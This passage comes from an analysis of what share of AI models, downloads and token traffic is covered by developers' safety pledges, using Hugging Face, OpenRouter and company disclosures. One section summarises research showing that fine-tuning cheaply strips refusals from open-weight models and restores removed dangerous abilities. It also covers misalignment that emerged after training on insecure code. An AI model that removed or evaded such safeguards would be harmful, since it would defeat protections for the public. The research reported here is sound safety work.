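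Composer 2 is an exception if Cursor's figures are right. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the model came from its base. That would mean Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's training, or nine times the EU threshold. More cases like this are likely as developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, which they can apply to another developer's model.

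Modifiers often can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model. When they can't, the Commission compares the compute they used for the modification with a third of the threshold that applied to the original model. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rule makes sense for deciding who should write documentation, because compute roughly tracks how much of the model is new. It is less suited to safety, because someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute.

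### Whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

A model can be safe because it refuses dangerous requests or because it lacks the knowledge to fulfil them. Refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a very small amount of further training could undo them, and that fine-tuning on harmless material could also accidentally weaken them. An independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 in the spring of 2026 found that one specialist could remove nearly all of the model's refusals on a standard test with less than $500 of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove than those on closed ones.

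Removing knowledge after training has not worked much better. Che and colleagues reported in 2025 that brief further training restored dangerous abilities that developers had tried to remove from their models. Leaving dangerous material out from the start was more durable. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. These models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood, with no loss of unrelated abilities.

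The models in that experiment were far smaller than frontier models, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Even so, the result is evidence that a developer's choices can limit what later modifiers can do. The protection from a pledge to filter training data would partly carry over to fine-tuned versions, unlike the protection from a pledge to train the model to refuse.

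Fine-tuning can also cause unintended harm. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without telling the user, and reported in 2025 that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about a fifth of the time. The parent model did not. Tests of a parent model therefore can't establish that every fine-tuned version will behave as well as the parent, even if its maker means no harm.

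To test how dangerous deliberate fine-tuning could make GPT-OSS, OpenAI researchers trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. Neither did as well as o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "high" danger threshold. The biology version was somewhat more capable than existing open-weight models, but OpenAI considered the difference small and released GPT-OSS.

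OpenAI's tests of roughly how dangerous a determined modifier could make its model are the best available evidence that a pledge can cover derivatives in advance. However, OpenAI set the threshold and ran the tests itself, although outside experts reviewed its method, and techniques for improving a model after release will keep getting better. A developer that tests only the version it intends to publish has no comparable evidence about derivatives.

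### Three ways to count a derivative

A measure of pledge coverage can give a fine-tuned model its parent's status, count it as uncovered, or give it the status of whoever modified it. The choice affects how much AI capability and use counts as covered.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from R1. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, noting that the Llama model was originally under Meta's licence, and it had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B is a Qwen model that Nvidia fine-tuned, also on text from R1, and Nvidia signed the pledge at Seoul. The table shows which ways of counting would treat each model as covered by a pledge.

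| Rule | DeepSeek's Llama derivative | Nvidia's Qwen derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its parent's status | Seoul, published-policy, any-pledge | any-pledge only |
| Loses its parent's status | none | none |
| Takes its modifier's status | any-pledge only | Seoul, published-policy, any-pledge |

The first and last rules give opposite answers for each model because either its parent or its maker signed at Seoul, but not both.

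The case for letting a derivative inherit its parent's pledge is that the parent supplies most of the derivative's abilities, and the parent's developer made the last decision that could have kept those abilities private. If Meta publishes a model that can help with a pathogen, a compressed copy can probably help too, and Meta's assessment before release is the only check either gets. The objection is that Meta would get credit for versions that someone had stripped of every safeguard, while Nvidia would get none for a derivative it had made and could have tested under its own policy.

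Counting every derivative as uncommitted gives a cautious minimum for coverage, because no pledge extends to a stranger's modifications and refusals don't reliably survive them. But the rule counts a compressed copy as uncommitted even if it behaves almost exactly like the original, so measured coverage would fall whenever people switched to a smaller file. It also excludes derivatives made by companies whose own promises clearly apply to them, as Nvidia's do to its fine-tune of Qwen.

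Classifying a fine-tuned model by whether its modifier signed a pledge best fits the wording of the Seoul commitments, since Nvidia's fine-tune is one of "their" models if it is capable enough to count as frontier AI. The modifier is also the only party that can test the finished model before release. But under this rule, a trivial change could switch a model between covered and uncovered. If Nvidia published a compressed copy of a Qwen model, the copy would count as covered even if Nvidia had done no safety work on it.

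The rules give very different totals when applied to all new derivatives. American and European models were the parents of about 30 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026, and nearly all of those parents came from Seoul signatories. Under inheritance, Seoul therefore covers about 30 per cent of new derivatives, down from about 90 per cent in November 2023 if current signatories are counted for that month. Under the any-pledge count, inheritance covers nearly all new derivatives, because that count includes Alibaba. The second rule gives zero by definition.

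Nobody has published the share of derivatives that signatories make themselves, but it is probably very small. The AI Wire reports that Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 (0.2 per cent) of the 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. Most of the rest come from the community, and individual volunteers don't sign safety pledges.

The effect on download coverage could also be large. In the download data that exclude same-day repeats, models published by Seoul signatories account for at most about 20 per cent of downloads, and models published by individuals and communities account for about 58 per cent. If all the models from individuals and communities were derivatives of signatories' models and inherited their pledges, coverage would be at most about 78 per cent. The true figure must be well below that, because many of those models descend from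 Qwen or DeepSeek and some are not derivatives.

Download figures that credit each model to its publisher implicitly follow the third rule. In Lambert and Brand's list of the most popular models with 50 to 100 billion parameters, Seoul signatories have 55 per cent of downloads. Crediting DeepSeek's distilled Llama to Meta would raise their share to 60 per cent.

The most defensible approach is to give compressed copies the pledge status of their parent model, and fine-tunes, adapters and merges the pledge status of whoever made them. Compression changes a model's behaviour little, while the other methods can change it a great deal. Hugging Face's existing labels distinguish these types, but many models would go unclassified because the labels are left blank. Analysts should put those models in a separate category and calculate coverage twice, once as if all of them were committed and once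 as if none were.

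## Router logs: which models receive API traffic

Router logs record model use, whereas download counts show only that someone fetched a model. For each request, OpenRouter records the time, the model and the number of tokens. Its logs measure use in tokens for both open-weight and closed models from many countries.

By these logs, the Seoul count covered about 79 per cent of tokens in the year to November 2025 and roughly 41 per cent in October 2026. OpenRouter carries only a small part of the world's AI traffic, and its customers aren't typical.

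### The 100-trillion-token study

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of these logs. The researchers, from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), analysed metadata on more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025, without seeing any prompts or answers. To learn what people used the models for, they relied on topic labels that OpenRouter had produced by running about 0.25 per cent of prompts through a Google text-classification service.

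Accounts billed in the United States used 47 per cent of tokens, followed by Singapore with 9 per cent, Germany with 8 and China with 6. These locations come from billing addresses, so a company that pays from one office for staff in ten countries counts as being in one place. This may help to explain Singapore's large share.

Closed models from outside China averaged 70 per cent of weekly tokens, open-weight models from outside China 13.7 per cent, and Chinese open-weight models 13.0 per cent. The Chinese open-weight share rose steeply, from as little as 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025.

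These results give a rough coverage figure for the year. Nearly all the closed models came from companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which are committed under every count. Aubakirova and colleagues also list the ten open-weight developers with the most tokens, and Seoul signatories had 35 per cent of the tokens on that list:

70 + (0.35 × 26.7) ≈ 79 per cent

The same calculation gives 75 per cent under the published-policy count and 95 per cent under the any-pledge count.

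More than half of open-weight tokens went to roleplay, meaning games, storytelling and conversations with invented characters. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models appeal to these users partly because they have looser content filters. If so, some people already choose models that refuse less, although they mostly want fiction rather than help with a crime.

### Chinese models' share in 2026

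Published figures for 2026 range from 30 per cent to more than 70, largely because they are shares of different things.

The highest early figure, from Lambert and Brand, is 72.7 per cent for January. It is a share of open-model tokens only, based on OpenRouter's monthly lists of the ten most-used open models. Open models had about a third of all traffic in late 2025, so this would be about 24 per cent of all tokens. DeepSeek had 31.1 per cent of open-model tokens, and Xiaomi, which is not known to have signed any of the pledges, had 27.2 per cent.

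In late February, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) presented 61 per cent as Chinese models' share of the whole platform. That is hard to reconcile with *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), a later analysis of OpenRouter's public data by the French business site JDN, which found that Chinese models took a lasting lead over American ones only around 19 March. The 61 per cent probably counted only the most popular models.

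CNBC's figures cover only US companies. Quartz (2026) reported in July that these companies had sent more than 30 per cent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in every week from 8 February, with a peak of 46 per cent. The average over the previous twelve months was 11 per cent. CNBC's sentence, reprinted in Human Progress' *Chinese AI Models Are Gaining Ground with US Companies*, refers to "tokens used by U.S. companies". The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* omits that qualification and gives the same numbers as shares of the platform's traffic.

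A second series shows Chinese models with a higher share of US companies' token use. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported about 58 per cent in July, triple the mid-January level, and 63 per cent in the first week of July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives a similar figure. CNBC's peak of 46 per cent, published on 7 July, does not fit this series well, possibly because the two use different rules for which accounts belong to US companies.

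JDN put the Chinese share of all tokens, across all customers, at nearly two-thirds in July. Many later news reports cover less of the traffic than they appear to. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 111.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for American models in the week to 22 November, but these figures cover only the nine most-used models, which OpenRouter's main chart names individually. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens that week, and the remaining 80 trillion went to models that the chart groups as "Others".

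Earlier reports also appear to count only the top-ranked models, though they don't state this. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gave Chinese models 61.2 trillion tokens for 7–13 September. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) for the week to 15 September, the seven Chinese models in the top nine add up to 61.1 trillion. The table treats the October figures in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* as the same kind of total.

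| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Chinese models in the top nine | American models in the top nine | Chinese share of those two | Chinese share of all tokens, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion | 21.8 trillion | 74% | 48% |
| 5–11 October | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion | 19.0 trillion | 82% | 50% |
| 16–22 November | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion | 19.2 trillion | 85% | 53% |

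In November, Chinese models accounted for 85 per cent of the leading models' tokens and 53 per cent of all tokens, counting only the named Chinese models. The true share of all tokens is higher, because some of the unnamed models are Chinese.

Coverage fell even though traffic to signatories' models grew, because traffic to other models grew much faster. In the week to 24 November 2025, OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens in total. A year later, the three American models in the top nine alone handled more than twice that.

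### Coverage in October 2026

The table shows total tokens by developer for the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter's list over the thirty days to late October.

| Developer | Tokens (trillions) | Share of the top ten | Committed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 165.7 | 37.8% | any-pledge |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 50.7 | 11.6% | Seoul, any-pledge |
| Unnamed ("stealth") | 46.9 | 10.7% | unknown |
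| Xiaomi | 38.8 | 8.9% | none |
| Tencent | 33.7 | 7.7% | any-pledge |
| OpenAI | 29.9 | 6.8% | all three counts |
| Nvidia | 24.8 | 5.7% | all three counts |
| StepFun | 24.7 | 5.6% | none known |
| Anthropic | 23.2 | 5.3% | all three counts |
| **Total** | **438.4** | **100%** | |

The third-largest entry comes from a single model, Space Bunny Alpha, whose developer OpenRouter doesn't name, so outsiders can't tell whether a pledge covers it. It is also unclear whether StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, has signed the Chinese commitments. If it has, the any-pledge figures would be a few points higher.

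The top ten models handled roughly 59 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens over thirty days, based on a total of about 737 trillion estimated from the weekly rate in early October. None of the ten is a Google model, though Google had about 20 per cent of requests in the week beginning 19 October. OpenRouter publishes developers' shares of requests, which can differ widely from their shares of tokens because a programming request often includes thousands of lines of code. In the 2025 study, requests involving code often exceeded 20,000 tokens, compared with an average of about 6,000.

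The next table gives coverage on each basis. For all tokens, the low end of the range counts every missing model, including Space Bunny Alpha, as uncommitted, and the high end counts them all as committed. The rough estimate assumes that tokens from models outside the top ten are split among developers in the same proportions as requests, and it counts Space Bunny Alpha as uncommitted.

| Count | Top ten models, by tokens | All models, by requests | All tokens, possible range | All tokens, rough estimate |
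|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published-policy | 18% | 44% | 11–57% | 28% |
| Seoul | 29% | 59% | 17–64% | 41% |
| Any-pledge | 75% | 92% | 45–91% | 82% |

The estimate for Seoul may be somewhat low, since all of Google's tokens must be outside the top ten. It would also soon be out of date. In a third-party copy of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* for the week beginning 2 November, DeepSeek's share of requests had risen from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent and Google's had dropped to 13.6. Coverage by requests fell from 59 to about 48 per cent in two weeks. A small part of that drop was due to MiniMax moving into the unnamed group.

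OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* describes a public dataset that lists the fifty most-used models each day and combines all others in one row. Analysts could narrow the range considerably by adding up a month of these totals by developer, which would leave far fewer unknowns than using only the top ten models.

Even with better data, the result would depend mostly on which pledges are counted. DeepSeek accounts for most of the difference between the Seoul and any-pledge counts in the router data, and Alibaba accounts for most of it in the download data. Alibaba had 46 per cent of the language-model downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked but only 4.7 per cent of OpenRouter's requests in late October, whereas DeepSeek had 6 per cent of downloads and more than a quarter of requests.

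### Weighting tokens by price

OpenRouter's data specialist Justin Summerville told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The gap is wider for some models. Park (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.14 per million input tokens, with GPT-5.5, at $5.00.

Token shares and spending shares can rank developers in opposite orders because prices per token differ. In April, Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) estimated that customers spent $25 million a month on Claude Opus 4.6, more than on any other model, although it ranked only about fourth by tokens, with 2.4 trillion. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro handled more than twice as many tokens, 5.5 trillion, but at about $1.50 per million, customers spent some $8 million on it, about a third as much.

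Codesota's estimate for Claude implies a price of about $10 per million tokens, which is probably too high. Developers charge less for text that a customer sends repeatedly, and Aubakirova and colleagues accounted for this discount when they calculated what customers paid in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model than Opus, cost $1.94 per million tokens, five times as much as the $0.39 for DeepSeek's V3 model from March 2025.

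The calculation below uses Summerville's range to reweight the October table by price. It leaves out Space Bunny Alpha and Nvidia's model, which was free. It prices OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokens at 1 and all tokens from Chinese models at either 0.4 or 0.1.

| Count | By tokens | Chinese models 60% cheaper | Chinese models 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published-policy | 14% | 30% | 63% |
| Seoul | 28% | 41% | 69% |
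| Any-pledge | 83% | 86% | 92% |

Coverage under the published-policy count at least doubles, and it more than quadruples at the wider price gap. The any-pledge count barely changes, because most of the cheap tokens came from developers that had signed at least one pledge. Using one price for all American tokens is a simplification, since OpenAI's entry, GPT-6 Luna, is probably cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5.

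Spending shows how much customers value the work better than tokens or requests do, and it suggests that they still pay committed developers for the harder tasks. Anthropic received more than 60 per cent of spending on programming for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied. But tokens or requests are better for measuring everyday harms, because a scam message does its victim the same harm whether the model that wrote it charged 14 cents or five dollars. Revenue share is also becoming weaker evidence of volume. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as customers moved to Chinese models.

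### Who uses a router

A company that has chosen Claude or GPT has little reason to use a router, because it can buy directly from the developer or from its usual cloud provider. JDN thinks this is why OpenAI never led OpenRouter's monthly rankings in the twelve months it studied. According to a16z's *State of AI* (2025), OpenAI's own API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. That is more than OpenRouter handled in a week the following month. Router logs also miss some Chinese traffic, because Chinese companies can buy directly from Alibaba or ByteDance. ByteDance is not among the nine largest developers in OpenRouter's October request chart.

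Routers attract people who want to compare models or change them often, and these customers respond to price. The Decoder reported that the American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and Lindy's chief executive said this saved millions. A bank that has spent a year getting one model through its security checks would switch less readily. The 2025 study leaves out much business use of this kind, along with models that companies run on their own machines. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, similarly argues that although OpenRouter's data show small models losing share, people run many of them on their own computers, where no router can log them.

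Free offers also distort the totals by temporarily raising a model's traffic. The free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash grew more than tenfold in seven days and handled 12.6 trillion tokens in a week of late October, more than any model from OpenAI or Anthropic. By the second week of November it had dropped out of the weekly top ten. In 2025, xAI led the rankings for three months while it was giving some of its models away, then fell out of the top five.

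Free models don't explain the Chinese lead, though. JDN calculated that free Chinese models made up only about 10 per cent of the platform's traffic. Free use also raises coverage when the developer has signed. Nvidia is a signatory, and its free Nemotron model supplied almost a third of the October tokens that count as covered under the published-policy rule.

Data from a second router would help separate the habits of OpenRouter's customers from those of the wider market. Asplund names the web company Vercel as another public gateway, but distinguishes both Vercel and OpenRouter from the gateways that large companies run behind their own firewalls. If Vercel's customers are also mostly independent developers and start-ups, agreement between the two routers' data would be weak evidence about banks, hospitals and government departments.

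Together, these biases probably make OpenRouter understate the share of API traffic that goes to committed developers outside China. They cast little doubt on the direction of change, because the platform's customers in 2025 were also developers looking for low prices, but they sent about 70 per cent of their tokens to closed models from outside China.

### When an American company hosts a Chinese model

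OpenRouter's rankings credit tokens to a model's developer, but another company often runs the model. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that many American start-ups use Chinese models through paid hosting companies, such as Featherless, so that their data stay in the United States. The 2025 study counted more than 70 companies supplying models through OpenRouter.

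Suppose a start-up in Texas sends requests to a Kimi model on an American company's servers. Moonshot, the uncommitted developer that built the model, cannot see the requests or block the user. The hosting company can do both and can add its own filters. Yet Moonshot's pledges determine whether the model counts as covered, even though the hosting company has more control over how people use it.

The requests are not covered even if the host is a Seoul signatory, such as Microsoft or Amazon, because the commitments apply to signatories' own models and systems. A cloud service could arguably count as a system, but Amazon would then have to assess every strong model it rents out, and the text doesn't clearly require that.

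Hosts that have made no pledge can still reduce risk by banning customers who are plainly planning attacks. The protection is limited because a banned customer can look for the same open-weight model at another host. If only one host in ten enforced strict rules, the main effect would be to move customers to the other nine.

Public data don't show how much of the traffic to uncommitted developers' models passes through signatories' servers. OpenRouter records the host of each request, as Aubakirova and colleagues note, but its public rankings group tokens by model and requests by developer. A table by host would show how many tokens from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek models pass through Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which could monitor them if they chose to extend their pledges to the models they host.

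## Company disclosures: estimating the whole inference market

Router logs cover only the traffic that customers send through a router. To estimate the committed share of all inference, an analyst has to add up the totals that companies and governments announce. Based on those totals, models from Seoul signatories processed between a quarter and two-thirds of the world's tokens in June 2026. Most of the uncertainty comes from China, where two state institutes published totals for that month that differ almost threefold.

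### Putting the announcements into one unit

Companies report tokens per minute, per month or per year. The table converts their figures to trillions of tokens a day, using 30-day months. One billion tokens a minute is 1.44 trillion a day.

| Who and what | Date | As announced | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 107 |
| Google, API only | May 2026 | 19 billion a minute | 27 |
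| Google, API only | October 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 |
| OpenAI, API only | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion a day | 8.6 |
| Microsoft | first half of 2025 | over 500 trillion | 2.8 |
| ByteDance, Doubao models | June 2026 | over 180 trillion a day | 180 |
| Alibaba, public cloud | 2025 | 28% of 1,944 trillion a year | 1.5 |
| China, all use | June 2026 | about 500 trillion a day | 500 |

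Google publishes the most. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) defined the API figure as tokens that Google's own models process "via direct API use by our customers". In May 2026 this was about 820 trillion tokens a month, 26 per cent of Google's headline total. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gave a total of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month and an API rate of 7 billion a minute for October 2025, which puts the API share at about 23 per cent. The rest comes from Search, the Gemini app and other products, and Google does not publish the split between them. The October 2026 rate comes from Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

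The Microsoft figure comes from *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, a newsletter article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE). The figure may cover a longer period than the article states. Microsoft had reported about 100 trillion tokens for the first quarter of 2025, so a half-year total of 500 trillion would mean that use quadrupled in the second quarter. Anthropic has no row because it does not appear to have published a comparable total.

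ByteDance's and Alibaba's figures are not comparable. ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day, which 李 (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*, took from a company launch event, covers every use of its Doubao models. Alibaba's 1.5 trillion covers only what its cloud customers bought. It combines a market total and a market share from the research firm IDC, both quoted in 世界新聞網's *AI推理需求爆發 中企搶建Token工廠 火山引擎市占奪冠* (2026). On the same measure, ByteDance's cloud arm had 49.5 per cent of the market, or 2.6 trillion tokens a day. 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) reports that Doubao's total use grew more than tenfold in the year after mid-2025, so it was at most 18 trillion a day in mid-2025. Cloud sales were therefore roughly a seventh of ByteDance's tokens, and its own apps and services presumably used most of the rest. Alibaba's total must also be well above 1.5 trillion.

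### Why a token count is a poor measure of use

Reasoning models use many tokens working through a problem before they answer. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. If Google moved all users of the older model to the newer one, their token use could rise about 17-fold with no increase in requests.

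Some tokens are processed without anyone choosing to use AI. Google adds AI summaries to ordinary searches, so looking up a train time adds to the total. Agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, also add to it by reading the same material repeatedly. Tencent reported that its Hunyuan 3 model handled 68 times as many tokens in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). The number of users is very unlikely to have grown that much.

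China's official figures also imply that software accounts for most token use. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) reports that the country had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June 2026. Dividing 500 trillion daily tokens among them gives about 714,000 tokens each, as much text as several long novels. The same article describes a livestream host who sold 100,000 monthly memberships of Alibaba's office agent, QwenWork, equivalent to about 2 trillion tokens. That is 20 million tokens per membership, or about 667,000 a day. Without automated use, the average Chinese user, including schoolchildren, would have to use more tokens each day than a QwenWork membership provides.

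Video may account for a good part of China's token total. A listed Chinese drama company, 中文在线, put short dramas and video generation at 55 per cent of the country's AI tokens. A ByteDance spokesman called the figure unreliable and said that video models took only about 10 per cent of his company's computing power, according to 联合早报's *豆包发言人指“一半算力用于视频和短剧”不实* (2026). Both figures could be true, because the first is a share of national tokens and the second is a share of one company's compute. Even if the true share is only half of what the drama company claimed, a large part of China's total is video generation, which has little to do with the dangers that most safety pledges address.

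Companies also split text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph can count as more tokens for one model than for another. In November, NDTV Profit's *China Plans To Strengthen AI Token Standards In Computing Push* reported that China's National Data Administration plans better standards for measuring and billing tokens. Until several countries have such standards, a coverage figure based on announced totals compares quantities that companies measured in different ways.

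### China's total

Up to the spring of 2026, the National Data Administration's figures rose quickly but consistently. Daily use went from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion in June 2025, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). The Fujian Provincial Government (2026) reported that it reached 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026.

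Two institutes linked to China's industry ministry gave different figures for the country's daily token use in June 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which drafted China's industry safety commitments, put it at about 500 trillion tokens, nearly four times the December 2025 level, according to IT之家's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿，是 2025 年 12 月的近 4 倍* (2026). The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) put it at more than 175 trillion, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至 6 月日均词元调用量超 175 万亿* (2026).

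ByteDance reported 180 trillion tokens a day in June for its own models, more than CCID's figure for all of China. CCID must have left out some of what ByteDance counts, or used older data.

CAICT's June figure implies growth that is hard to explain fully. In early April ByteDance reported 120 trillion tokens a day, and the national total for March was 140 trillion, so everyone else in China used about 20 trillion. CAICT's figure implies that everyone else used 320 trillion by June, a sixteenfold rise in about three months, while ByteDance's own use grew by half. New models, coding agents and a broader definition could explain some of that rise. They probably don't explain all of it, because CAICT's implied figure for December, about 125 trillion, is only a quarter higher than the administration's.

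Neither number is safe to use alone. ByteDance's 180 trillion plus everyone else's 20 trillion in March gives a reasonable minimum of 200 trillion tokens a day, and 500 trillion serves as the upper figure. The higher number has wider official backing, since 联合早报's *中国日均词元调用量破500万亿 应用将覆盖2万企业* also reported it alongside an industry ministry plan in September. But the blue book released at the World Internet Conference in November still quoted the administration's 140 trillion for March.

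### A rough global estimate

An earlier estimate shows how much guesswork is involved. Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist, estimated world inference at 88 trillion tokens a day in September 2025. He took Google's published figure of 33 trillion, assumed the same for Microsoft, and added 5 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic and 2 trillion each for six companies that host open-weight models. He labelled the OpenAI and Anthropic figures "Estimates from thin air!" and left out China, which was already using more than 30 trillion tokens a day. He also gave Microsoft's use in early 2025 as 1.7 trillion tokens a month, but Microsoft had announced 50 trillion a month, or about 1.7 trillion a day. Google's volume was therefore about 20 times Microsoft's, not the 574 times he calculated.

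The next table gives an estimate for June 2026 under the Seoul count, in trillions of tokens a day. Each row credits tokens to the model's developer, so OpenAI's row includes tokens from OpenAI models that Microsoft sells.

| | Low coverage | Middle, China at 500 | Middle, China at 200 | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 107 | 107 | 107 | 107 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 60 | 60 | 107 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
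| Other signatories outside China | 10 | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Uncommitted models used outside China | 60 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| China, all use | 500 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Zhipu and MiniMax, as a share of China | 2% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| **World total** | **719** | **757** | **457** | **564** |
| **Seoul coverage** | **24%** | **33%** | **52%** | **66%** |

**Google.** All four cases use the total from May, the only row outside China with a recent company figure behind it.

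**OpenAI.** The low case assumes that OpenAI's API grew as fast as Google's after October 2025. Google's rate rose from 7 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute by July 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Applying the same growth to the OpenAI API's 8.6 trillion tokens a day gives 27 trillion. This is certainly too low because it leaves out ChatGPT. The high case assumes that OpenAI matches Google, which is conceivable because OpenAI had slightly more computing capacity than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. The middle case allows slightly more for ChatGPT and Microsoft's sales than for the API.

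**Anthropic and the other signatories.** The first case for Anthropic is 15 trillion, triple Tunguz's guess of 5 trillion, and each later case doubles the one before it. The row for other signatories covers Meta, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and the remaining companies, and its figures are guesses that aren't based on any disclosure.

The uncommitted models used outside China are mostly Chinese open-weight models that customers reach through routers and hosting companies. One host, Together AI, was processing 2 trillion tokens a day in September 2025. If six hosts of that size each tripled their volume, they would process 36 trillion tokens a day, some of them for models from signatories such as Meta.

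**Zhipu and MiniMax.** The three largest clouds in IDC's data had 87.5 per cent of China's public-cloud tokens in 2025, which left 12.5 per cent for all other sellers combined. A 10 per cent share for these two smaller developers is therefore generous, though the larger clouds may also sell these developers' models.

Changing China's total from 500 to 200 trillion tokens moves the middle estimate by 19 points. Changing OpenAI's figure from 27 to 107 trillion, with China at 500, moves it by only 7 points, from 30 to 37 per cent. A reliable count of China's tokens would therefore narrow the estimate more than disclosure by OpenAI would.

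Coverage is much higher outside China, at 88 per cent in the middle cases and 73 to 97 per cent in the outer ones. Inside China, it equals the combined market share of Zhipu and MiniMax. The worldwide figure in effect averages two very different markets, so the 88 per cent figure is more useful to a policymaker in Europe or America.

The published-policy count drops Zhipu, MiniMax and Mistral and gives at most 30 per cent in one middle case and 50 per cent in the other. The any-pledge count adds ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek. It gives 89 per cent in both middle cases, assuming that developers on no list, such as Moonshot and Xiaomi, have a tenth of China's tokens and that all tokens in the row for uncommitted models abroad still count as uncommitted. The dispute over China's total then no longer matters, because nearly all of the disputed tokens belong to companies that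 signed the Chinese commitments.

### How much of the total passes through routers

Published comparisons put Google's traffic at either about 13 times or 35 to 40 times OpenRouter's. The lower ratio divides Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by the roughly 250 trillion that Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* gives for OpenRouter. For the same Google total, the higher ratio implies 80 to 91 trillion for OpenRouter. OpenRouter was growing so fast that using a figure a few months older is enough to explain the difference.

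Both ratios compare OpenRouter, which sells only API access, with everything Google does. The table separates the two effects.

| Google's tokens | Google (trillion a month) | OpenRouter (trillion a month) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products, older OpenRouter total | 3,200 | 80–91 (implied) | 35–40 |
| All products, Sacra's total | 3,200 | 250 | 13 |
| API only, May 2026 rate | 821 | 250 | 3.3 |
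| API only, October 2026 | 1,382 | 737 | 1.9 |

By October, OpenRouter was handling more than half as many tokens as Google's API, although some of Google's API traffic arrives through OpenRouter. The 35-fold figure greatly understates how important routers had become by then.

Routers still handle a small share of the world's tokens. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter processes about 8 trillion tokens a day, or 1 to 2 per cent of the middle estimates of the world total. If world use grew as fast as use of Google's API between the July and October announcements, OpenRouter's share had reached 2 to 4 per cent by October.

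Seoul coverage on OpenRouter was about 41 per cent in October, which happens to fall between the two middle estimates for the world. OpenRouter's figure is low because its customers favour cheap Chinese models, while the world estimates are low because China's home market is so large.

### Users and money as weights

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The Gemini app reached 1 billion monthly users in October, and China had more than 700 million generative AI users in June. If nobody used both ChatGPT and Gemini, the two apps would have 2.2 billion of the combined 2.9 billion users, or 76 per cent. If every Gemini user also used ChatGPT, the share would be 63 per cent.

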